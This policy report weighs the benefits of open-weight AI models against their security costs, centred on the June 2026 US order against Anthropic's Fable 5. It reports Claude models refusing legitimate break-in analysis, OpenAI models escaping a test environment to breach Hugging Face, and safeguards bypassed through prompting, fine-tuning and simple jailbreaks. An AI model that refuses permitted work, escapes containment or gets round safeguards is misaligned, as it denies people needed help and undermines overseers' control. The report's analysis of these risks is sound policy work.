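# Open-weight AI models: how governments can keep them available and commercially viable, and what that costs in security and control

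## What is an open-weight model, and what are governments trying to balance?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that together determine what it does. Anyone with suitable computers can download the weights, run the model and change it. The best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, use closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and people use the model by sending questions to those computers and receiving answers.

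The OECD's *AI openness* reports that open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large models on which others build products) in 2025. Many governments would like these models to remain available. They also worry that people can use a capable model to cause harm, and that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released.

### Weights, training and access

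A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The developer feeds the network text, has it predict what comes next, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights whenever the prediction is off. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) compares the weights to billions or trillions of numerical dials. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

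Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting weights are stored in files that can be copied for almost nothing, and most of the policy problem comes from this difference in cost.

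Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behaviour or skills. It is far cheaper than the first stage. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university on a language with few speakers. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. These refusals are stored in the weights, like everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can remove them with more training.

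Distillation is another way to transfer skills. A developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher". This requires only the teacher's answers, not its weights, so closed models can serve as teachers too. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation cannot by itself surpass the best existing model, because it needs a teacher, but it helps others catch up.

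Hosted access means using a model that runs on someone else's computers, through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. The host sees every request and can filter requests, cut off a customer, fix a fault for all users at once, or raise the price. A closed model is hosted by its developer or a partner the developer chooses, while almost anyone can host an open-weight model.

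### From closed service to open source

Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of release that developers can choose from, starting with models that outsiders cannot use at all. Four degrees are enough to follow the policy debate.

| Step | What the user gets | Example | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers, through an app or API | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | The weights, and the power to monitor, change or end the service |
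| Gated download | The weights, after asking for them and accepting terms | Llama 4 (Meta) | A list of who asked, and the licence terms |
| Open weights | The weights, with no request needed | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | The licence terms |
| Fully open source | The weights, the training data and the code | Olmo 3 (Ai2, a US research institute) | Little beyond a claim to credit |

The gate in the second row restricts access less than it appears to. Meta asks people to leave their details and accept its licence before they download Llama 4, but if an approved user posts a copy elsewhere, anyone can get the model without Meta's approval. For most purposes, a gated download that many people can get approved for is an open-weight release with a record of who signed up.

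The line between the last two rows causes more confusion, because companies and journalists often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, places Nvidia's Nemotron models between the two in his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), because Nvidia publishes much of the training data but not all of it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information required by the formal definition of open-source AI. Without the data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild a model or fully check what went into it. They can still run and alter it with the weights alone, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to the weights as what matters most for governance.

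A download also comes with a licence. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, and Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss use the similar Apache 2.0. Both licences allow people to use, modify, sell and share the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Other companies write their own terms. Amazon did this for Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes that licence as fairly generous but not open-source. Such terms may do little to restrain users. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of them, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

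### One release, from upload to use

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Z.ai had full control of the model until it uploaded the weights. It could leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, offer it only as a hosted service or decide not to release it. Some developers offer a model through their own API before they release the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering API access on 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, Moonshot could watch how people used the model and could still decide to withhold the weights.

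A government also has the most control before a model's weights are uploaded, because a test or ban at that stage covers every later copy. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. According to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), the draft would approve open-source technology automatically, so for now it would add an approval step without stopping open releases.

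Most open models are hosted on Hugging Face, a US company whose site held more than 3 million public models in late 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* showed about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, within weeks of its release. (This is not a count of users, since one company may download the same file many times.) People store copies on their own disks and post them on other sites, called mirrors. Z.ai could delete its page, Hugging Face could remove the model, and a government could order Hugging Face to do so. Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to casual misuse, but removals don't affect the copies that people already hold.

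Next, somebody makes the model smaller. Nvidia, for example, published a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight less precisely, a technique called quantisation. A model with a trillion weights fills about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about half a terabyte at 4 bits. The compressed model may lose some accuracy, but it runs faster and on cheaper machines. It is also a different file, so a regulator who searched for exact copies of the original would miss it.

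Others fine-tune the models, and developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to 凤凰网. Most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face report summarised by the business news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Such reuse makes it hard to write a rule about a model's origin. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert could not tell how the order would apply to a model that someone else had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs.

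Once the weights are uploaded, companies that may never have spoken to the developer start to sell access to the model. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models by volume of text on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, were open-weight. Seven of those eight came from China. Governments can regain some of the control lost in the upload by regulating hosting companies, which have addresses, customers and records. They can require these companies to filter requests or to know who their customers are. They have no such control over a person who runs the model on private hardware, at least until some harm comes to light.

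In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to use Claude models to analyse the break-in, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, which helped it work out how the intrusion had occurred. The MIT licence allowed Nvidia to compress the model and Hugging Face to use it without Z.ai's permission. If Z.ai had found a dangerous flaw in the model, it could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

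Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models, which gives regulators some help. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of the model pages on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of all downloads. That is roughly 44,000 pages out of nearly 3 million. A government that wants to influence ordinary use can concentrate on those pages and on the big hosts. Stopping a determined attacker is much harder, because the attacker needs only one copy.

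### Who makes the leading models

In December 2026 the strongest open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places it about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The other main Chinese developers are Alibaba with Qwen, DeepSeek, and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. In the United States, Amazon's Ergo leads, with 1.1 trillion weights. Nvidia (Nemotron), Meta (Muse Spark Open) and the start-up Thinking Machines (Inkling) also publish weights. OpenAI (gpt-oss) and Google (Gemma) do too, but keep their most capable systems closed. Europe's best-known developer of open-weight models is the French company Mistral.

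The gaps between these models are large. Amazon (2026) published scores on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering: 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2 for Ergo, 69.5 for GLM-5.3, 59.1 for Mistral Large 4, 56.6 for Muse Spark Open and 3.7 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Amazon ran the tests itself and, as KIberblick points out, did not compare Ergo with DeepSeek. Governments worry mostly about the largest models, but most downloads are of small ones. According to 华尔街见闻, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

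### Three aims that pull against each other

Governments want three things from open-weight models. They want people to be able to lawfully obtain and run the models (availability), someone to be able to afford to keep making them (commercial viability), and dangerous capabilities not to spread unchecked (security).

People who disagree about policy often prioritize different aims on this list. Brookings focuses on availability and viability, and argues that the greatest threat to American leadership in AI would be new rules that hold back the country's open-weight developers. Özcan and colleagues put security first and would let a developer publish an advanced model's weights only after showing that it is safe enough. Each position makes at least one of the other aims harder to achieve.

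Availability and commercial viability conflict when a developer sets licence terms. If Moonshot lets everyone host Kimi K3 for free, rival hosts can sell access to the model without having paid any of its training costs. Moonshot therefore requires a separate agreement from hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has a similar threshold for its M3 model, as Lambert sets out. As a result, the large hosts that could bring the model to the most people must negotiate first.

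GLM-5.3 is a recent example of the conflict between availability and security. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks during that interval. Z.ai cannot take this ability away from people who already have the weights. But Hugging Face's investigators got help from the same family of models for much the same reason, since no outside company could make the model refuse.

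Security measures can also affect whether AI developers are commercially viable. Since 2022 the United States has restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced AI chips, largely on security grounds, and a laboratory with fewer chips can serve fewer paying customers. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Krywko that the chip shortage does not fully explain why Chinese companies publish their weights, but makes it more attractive because other companies can then run the models on their own machines. If Chan is right, restrictions meant to slow the spread of Chinese AI have reduced its developers' income and given them another reason to publish their weights.

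## What do open weights give a country or a company that a hosted model does not?

Supporters of open-weight models make five main claims: no supplier can cut off a model that the user already holds, sensitive data can stay on the user's own machines, users can adapt the model to their own language and work, competition between hosts lowers prices, and outsiders can inspect the model. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, because in June 2026 a US government order cut off all users of two leading hosted models for almost three weeks.

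### The June 2026 order

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

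The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order denied attackers little that they couldn't get from other models. But Anthropic had an interest in the result,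 and its test covered only this one bypass.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security risks and deal with them, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before, so customers got back a somewhat different product.

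The legal basis for the ban was thin. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The letter cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology. Yet the ban applied to foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence use it had in mind.

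A more basic problem is that a company may not be exporting anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses a hosted model never receives the weights, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein thinks export-control authority plausibly covers the weights themselves, and arguably dangerous answers, but doubts that it covers all remote use. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on similar grounds.

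Customers lost access the same evening despite these doubts. Another such order is possible. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a congressional hearing in July that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. Kessler added that companies now know the agency has tools to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the government's voluntary testing process.

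The first claim for openness holds up well. An order to a developer cannot switch off a copy of a model on a hospital's own server. A customer who uses an open-weight model through an American host could still lose that service overnight, but could then move the same model to another host or to its own machines, which Anthropic's customers could not do. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, warns against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, since it may have reflected a real security concern. The motive affects how likely a repeat is, but it matters less to a customer deciding whether to keep a fallback, because a well-meant order also stops the service.

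### Did the order cause the releases that followed?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that launches by Z.ai, the city of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese company Sakana AI soon after the order were all responses to it. The dates alone do not establish that.

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). Z.ai could not have trained a model with 753 billion weights in response to the order, so the order can have moved the launch by a few days or weeks at most. Chang, in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*, writes only that the launch "coincided" with the order. The marketing looks more like a response to it. Z.ai promises "no regional limits,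 technical access without borders" on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM 5.2 FP8*. Z.ai's shares rose 32.8% on the following Monday, although investors may have been reacting to the quality of the model as well as to the absence of its American rivals.

Rio's project and the city's reasons for it predate the order, though the June release may have been timed to the news. Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026) presented a family of six models called Rio 3 Open on 2 April, ten weeks before the order, and PromptLayer's *Rio-3.0-Open* dates one of them to January. The head of the city's technology company also said in April that Rio wanted to develop AI without depending on foreign platforms.

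Sakana AI's Fugu is a hosted service, not an open-weight model. It passes each request to one or more models made by other companies and combines their answers. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* mentions the order by name and advertises top performance "without the risk of export controls", though Fugu was already in beta testing in April. Pokee AI's *Sakana AI Ships Fugu, an Orchestration Model That Claims Fable 5 Performance* lists the models behind it at launch as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, all closed and American. Fugu can switch to another model if one becomes unavailable, but a broad enough US order would have cut off all three.

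So the order gave these organisations a sales argument for products they had been preparing for months. It is harder to establish whether it led customers to switch. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls have repeatedly pushed buyers towards foreign alternatives, citing night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. That is a good reason to expect some effect, but few large organisations can change suppliers in eighteen days, and those that began to do so in June may have been planning it anyway.

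European governments called for more technological independence while also trying to get the closed models back. A European Commission spokesperson said the order further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder. French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published three days after the order, called for greater European digital autonomy. At the G7 summit in Évian, President Emmanuel Macron discussed ways to deploy the closed models through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. Anthropic could not restore access on its own, so the EU had to raise the matter with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU's own cybersecurity agency was among those cut off.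 These efforts to regain access suggest that European leaders did not think GLM-5.2 could do everything they wanted from Fable and Mythos.

### Data, adaptation, price and inspection

Open weights let a country or company process sensitive data on its own machines. A hosted model may come with conditions that rule this out. For Fable 5, Anthropic required that it keep customer data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards, and it admitted that this hurt it with customers. A hospital or ministry that may not let records leave the building cannot accept such a condition, but it can run an open-weight model on site. Rio's city government gave local processing of sensitive information as one of its reasons for Rio 3 Open. Brookings adds that a local model keeps working when the network fails and avoids the delay of sending data to a distant computer, which matters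 for something like a rescue drone.

These benefits depend on running the model locally. The weights of GLM-5.2 take up 1.51 terabytes, so an ordinary office computer cannot run it. Many users of the largest open models will therefore rent access from a host and send it their data. They can still choose between hosts, perhaps including one in their own country. Full privacy is most realistic for users of smaller models and for organisations that can afford the hardware to run large ones.

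Open weights let others adapt a model, and examples are easy to find. Rio built its large model on Alibaba's Qwen, the source of many other derivatives, as did the developers of national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo written with the Carnegie Endowment after a workshop on 17 June, finds that countries building their own capacity tend to look for cheaper, multilingual models suited to markets that the big companies neglect. The derivative counts do not measure quality. A local version of an open model may handle a regional language or a city's paperwork better than a hosted model does, or it may be weaker, so a buyer would have to test both on the task in question.

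Brookings also argues that closed developers will build only a few harnesses (the software that lets a model carry out a task such as writing code) for their own models, while anyone can build one for an open model. This seems overstated, because outsiders can also build products on a closed model's API, as Sakana did with Fugu. But Sakana needs continued permission from the companies whose models Fugu uses.

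There is fairly strong evidence that open-weight models are cheaper to use. Hosts charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. When Willison looked in June, nine companies offered GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, and almost all charged $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million of output. GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, and recent versions of Claude Opus cost $5 and $25, so output from the closed models was about six or seven times as expensive.

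Prices per token exaggerate the saving, though, if the cheaper model needs more tokens. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task on its main index, compared with 26,000 for the previous version. At $4.40 per million tokens, GLM-5.2's output costs about 19 cents per task, the same as Claude Opus would cost if it used 7,600 tokens. It is also hard to tell how much of the low price is due to competition. Nine hosts charge almost the same amount, which may be because competition has pushed the price down to their costs or because they copied Z.ai's price list. A closed developer can cut its prices too, but it can't commit itself never to raise them, whereas a customer of an open model can switch hosts if one raises its price.

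The last claimed advantage of open weights is that they allow inspection. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking. Researchers can also retrain it, study its internal activity, and be sure that the version they tested last month is the one they are testing today. Outsiders test closed models too. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, though they did so by invitation.

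Inspecting weights is nevertheless much less informative than reading open-source software. A programmer can find a mistake in source code by reading it line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Developers also rarely disclose all their training data, so outsiders often cannot find out why a model behaves as it does. The next section covers the dispute over whether this kind of access helps defenders more than attackers.

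### The letter of 24 July

Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations made most of these arguments in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that contains no supporting data. They argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task, create competition among chipmakers and cloud companies as well as model developers, and protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but reply that closed models can also be breached or misused and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

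The signatories ask US policymakers for several things:

- more computing power for start-ups and researchers
- public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods
- no "premature restrictions" on open models
- support for applications that spread AI through the economy
- a distinction between ordinary distillation and the unlawful extraction of value from closed models, with narrow legal remedies for the latter

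Most of the signatories would profit from what they asked for. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run open models, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave rent out computers. Hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI can sell access to models that others paid to train. Software companies such as Notion and Zendesk would like to pay less for the AI in their products, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in startups that build on open models. Palantir, a US defence contractor, also signed. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it had already been advising customers to use open weights so they could "control their fate".

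OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, although they keep their best models closed. They gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't call on anyone to publish a particular model, and its wording on distillation allows for legal action against companies that copy closed ones. Anthropic did not sign, but Amazon, one of its major investors, did. Amazon's researchers wrote the report behind the June order, but the company also released an open-weight model of its own in December.

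The signatories' interests don't make their arguments wrong. Customers have a legitimate interest in lower prices and protection from lock-in, and it happens to match the interest of companies that sell chips and hosting. But even a broad list of signatories is weak evidence about safety, because most of these companies would gain from more open models and would bear only a small part of the harm if one were misused. Mozilla and Hugging Face, two sources of figures on open models, also signed.

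### How many people use open models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of token traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They do not explain how they calculated these percentages, which may not be comparable because the first seems to cover all traffic and the second only the leading models. The Chinese models' share probably did rise, though, since that fits Mozilla's August ranking of the models on OpenRouter.

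OpenRouter is also an unusual marketplace because its customers are mostly developers who want to compare and switch between models. Its figures exclude a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or a laboratory that runs Qwen on its own machines. Counting tokens can also distort measures of use. GLM-5.2 uses about 65% more output tokens per task than its predecessor, so a developer who upgraded and did exactly the same work would seem to be using open models far more. Shares of spending would also differ from shares of tokens. If all of the 61% sold at GLM-5.2's output price and the rest at Claude Opus's, the open models would receive only about 22% of the money.

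Download counts on Hugging Face can also overstate or understate use. PromptLayer lists 148,000 downloads for Rio-3.0-Open but only five "likes" from users, so repeated automated downloads may account for much of the total. But a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees. Counts of derivative models mix serious adaptations with simple compressed copies of the same model.

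These figures show that developers use open-weight models heavily and that Chinese models lead among them, but not that most AI users use an open model. One company, Anthropic, said in June that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Use of open models may have grown since. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* had predicted an "explosion in usage" once open models could match Claude Opus 4.5 at coding, and judged that GLM-5.2 reached that level less than seven months after Opus 4.5 came out.

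### What a country still depends on

Governments often call the goal AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run and govern the AI it depends on without a foreign supplier's permission. Open weights provide part of this. The table compares what would happen if a foreign government cut off each of three things.

| What the foreign government cuts off | Closed hosted model | Open weights on a rented foreign host | Open weights on the country's own machines |
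|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted service | Work stops at once | Work stops until the user moves the model elsewhere | Nothing changes |
| New versions | The old version lasts until the developer retires it | The old version keeps working but falls behind | The old version keeps working but falls behind |
| Sales of AI chips to the country | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Existing machines keep running, but replacing or adding to them gets harder |

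A country that moves from a foreign service to its own machines needs more chips, so it becomes more exposed to chip controls (last row). But it gains time, because a ban on chip sales would leave its existing machines running for years, whereas the June order took effect within hours.

Few countries can make those chips. eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* reports that European AI companies still rely heavily on chips, cloud services and underlying models that the United States controls. Chinese hardware may offer a second source. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5 ban* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. A country outside both camps could then choose between two foreign suppliers, which is better than having only one, but it would still depend on them.

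The other weak point is access to new versions. Rio can keep its current model forever, but a model can be overtaken within months. GLM-5.2 led the open models in June, and by December Z.ai had a better one. Rio's base model came from Alibaba, which will decide whether to publish a successor. The Chinese government may also have a say if its proposed approval step for sharing models abroad takes effect. If the releases stopped, Rio could keep fine-tuning the weights it has, but to replace them with something equally advanced, it would need another open developer or the money to train a leading system from scratch.

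For these reasons the Stanford memo prefers the term "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to make choices in its own interest, and reports that experts widely regard complete self-sufficiency as unfeasible. It predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with domestic capacity, often using modified open models, in case that access fails. How well this works depends on the task. A city summarising planning applications can probably manage for years with a "good enough" model, but an agency defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest models may not. For such purposes the memo suggests that the US government could offer assured access to the country's best models in return for safety commitments, but adds that many countries do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner.

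## What does releasing the weights change about security?

Nobody can cut off a customer or an attacker who has the weights. A developer that publishes them gives up most of its safeguards and can no longer see how people use the model or withdraw it.

### Safeguards, monitoring and recall

A closed developer usually combines trained refusals with classifiers and with bans on customers who misuse the service. The classifiers and bans do nothing about people who run the weights themselves. The refusals do come with the download, but users can remove them cheaply. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this point in a July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

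Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, but all failed against safeguarded Claude models. That paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But AISI, which has no model to sell, also found that safeguards barely got in the way when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Closed models' safeguards fail too, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5, but Anthropic could then strengthen them for every user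 at once.

The second loss is the ability to monitor use. A closed developer can connect suspicious requests and warn the likely victims, but nobody sees what people do with a model on private hardware. Past harm is also hard to count, because investigators may study a break-in for weeks without learning which model, if any, the attacker used. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

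Third, the developer loses the ability to correct a mistake after release, so it has to rely more on the tests it runs beforehand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still release the model because it could monitor how people used it and restrict it later. A developer with the same doubt about an open model has to decide whether to accept the risk before it releases the weights.

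### Marginal risk

A release can have all these drawbacks and still add little danger if attackers already have something just as good. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. You can, in principle, estimate it by subtracting the harm expected without the release from the harm expected with it, but Zhang notes that people find it hard to agree on what to compare the release with.

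One example is a criminal who wants to break into a company's network after the release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI tested the model on 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest require roughly the skills of someone like a data analyst, and the hardest usually require more than ten years of security experience. AISI also tested it on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One range simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table compares GLM-5.2 with what the criminal could already use.

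| Already available | How it compares with GLM-5.2 | What GLM-5.2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | They find published facts and code, but the criminal has to do the work | It does some of the work itself |
| Closed models | Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well on the short tasks | Nobody can monitor or ban the user, and a task costs about $6 instead of $15 |
| Other open models | DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks | About three months of progress, at a higher price than V4-Pro |

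How much the released weights help depends on the criminal. Someone who can already trick a closed model into helping gains some privacy and a lower price. Someone whom Anthropic would have caught and banned gains the real but modest difference between V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The gain over a search engine is the hardest to estimate, because AISI tested models working alone and did not compare people working with and without a model. An experienced hacker may have gained almost nothing, while a beginner may have gained a lot or may still have failed.

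The choice of comparison matters most when a new model leads all the other open ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The closed models came with monitoring and the power to ban users, and GLM-5.2 did not. For anyone those safeguards would have stopped, the right comparison is therefore the best existing open model, even though a developer could point to the closed models to argue that the release added nothing new. By the same reasoning, a second open model no better than GLM-5.2 would have added very little, unless it was much cheaper or ran on much smaller machines.

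Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups attempt some attack each year and 10 succeed with existing tools. A new open model raises that to 12, and its developer correctly reports a small marginal risk. The next developer takes 12 as the starting point, and its model raises the number to 14. After five such releases, 20 groups succeed, twice as many as at the start, although no release added more than two. Detecting this requires comparing each release with a fixed starting point, such as the open models of a year earlier, as well as with the latest rival.

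AISI found that the gap between open and closed models broadly held between June and December 2026. Both kinds of model improved, however, so attackers with open models became much better equipped. In June, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 of the 32 steps on AISI's corporate network and then stalled. In August, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues compare this ability to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too risky for general release in April. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences.

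Developers sometimes argue that a rival would soon have released an equally capable model anyway. If the rival would have done so three months later, the release adds only three months of harm. This reasoning is sound for one developer, but the rival can argue the same, and if both rely on it, both release models they might otherwise have withheld.

### How far behind are open models?

The capability lag is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given measure. To calculate it, researchers find the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open model and count the time between the two releases. AISI measured the lag for hacking in July. Lee and Barry (2026) did the same for the research group Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka measured the lag for general ability in December.

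| Study | Open models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks, plus simulated attacks on whole networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis's index of general ability | About 3 months (93 days) |

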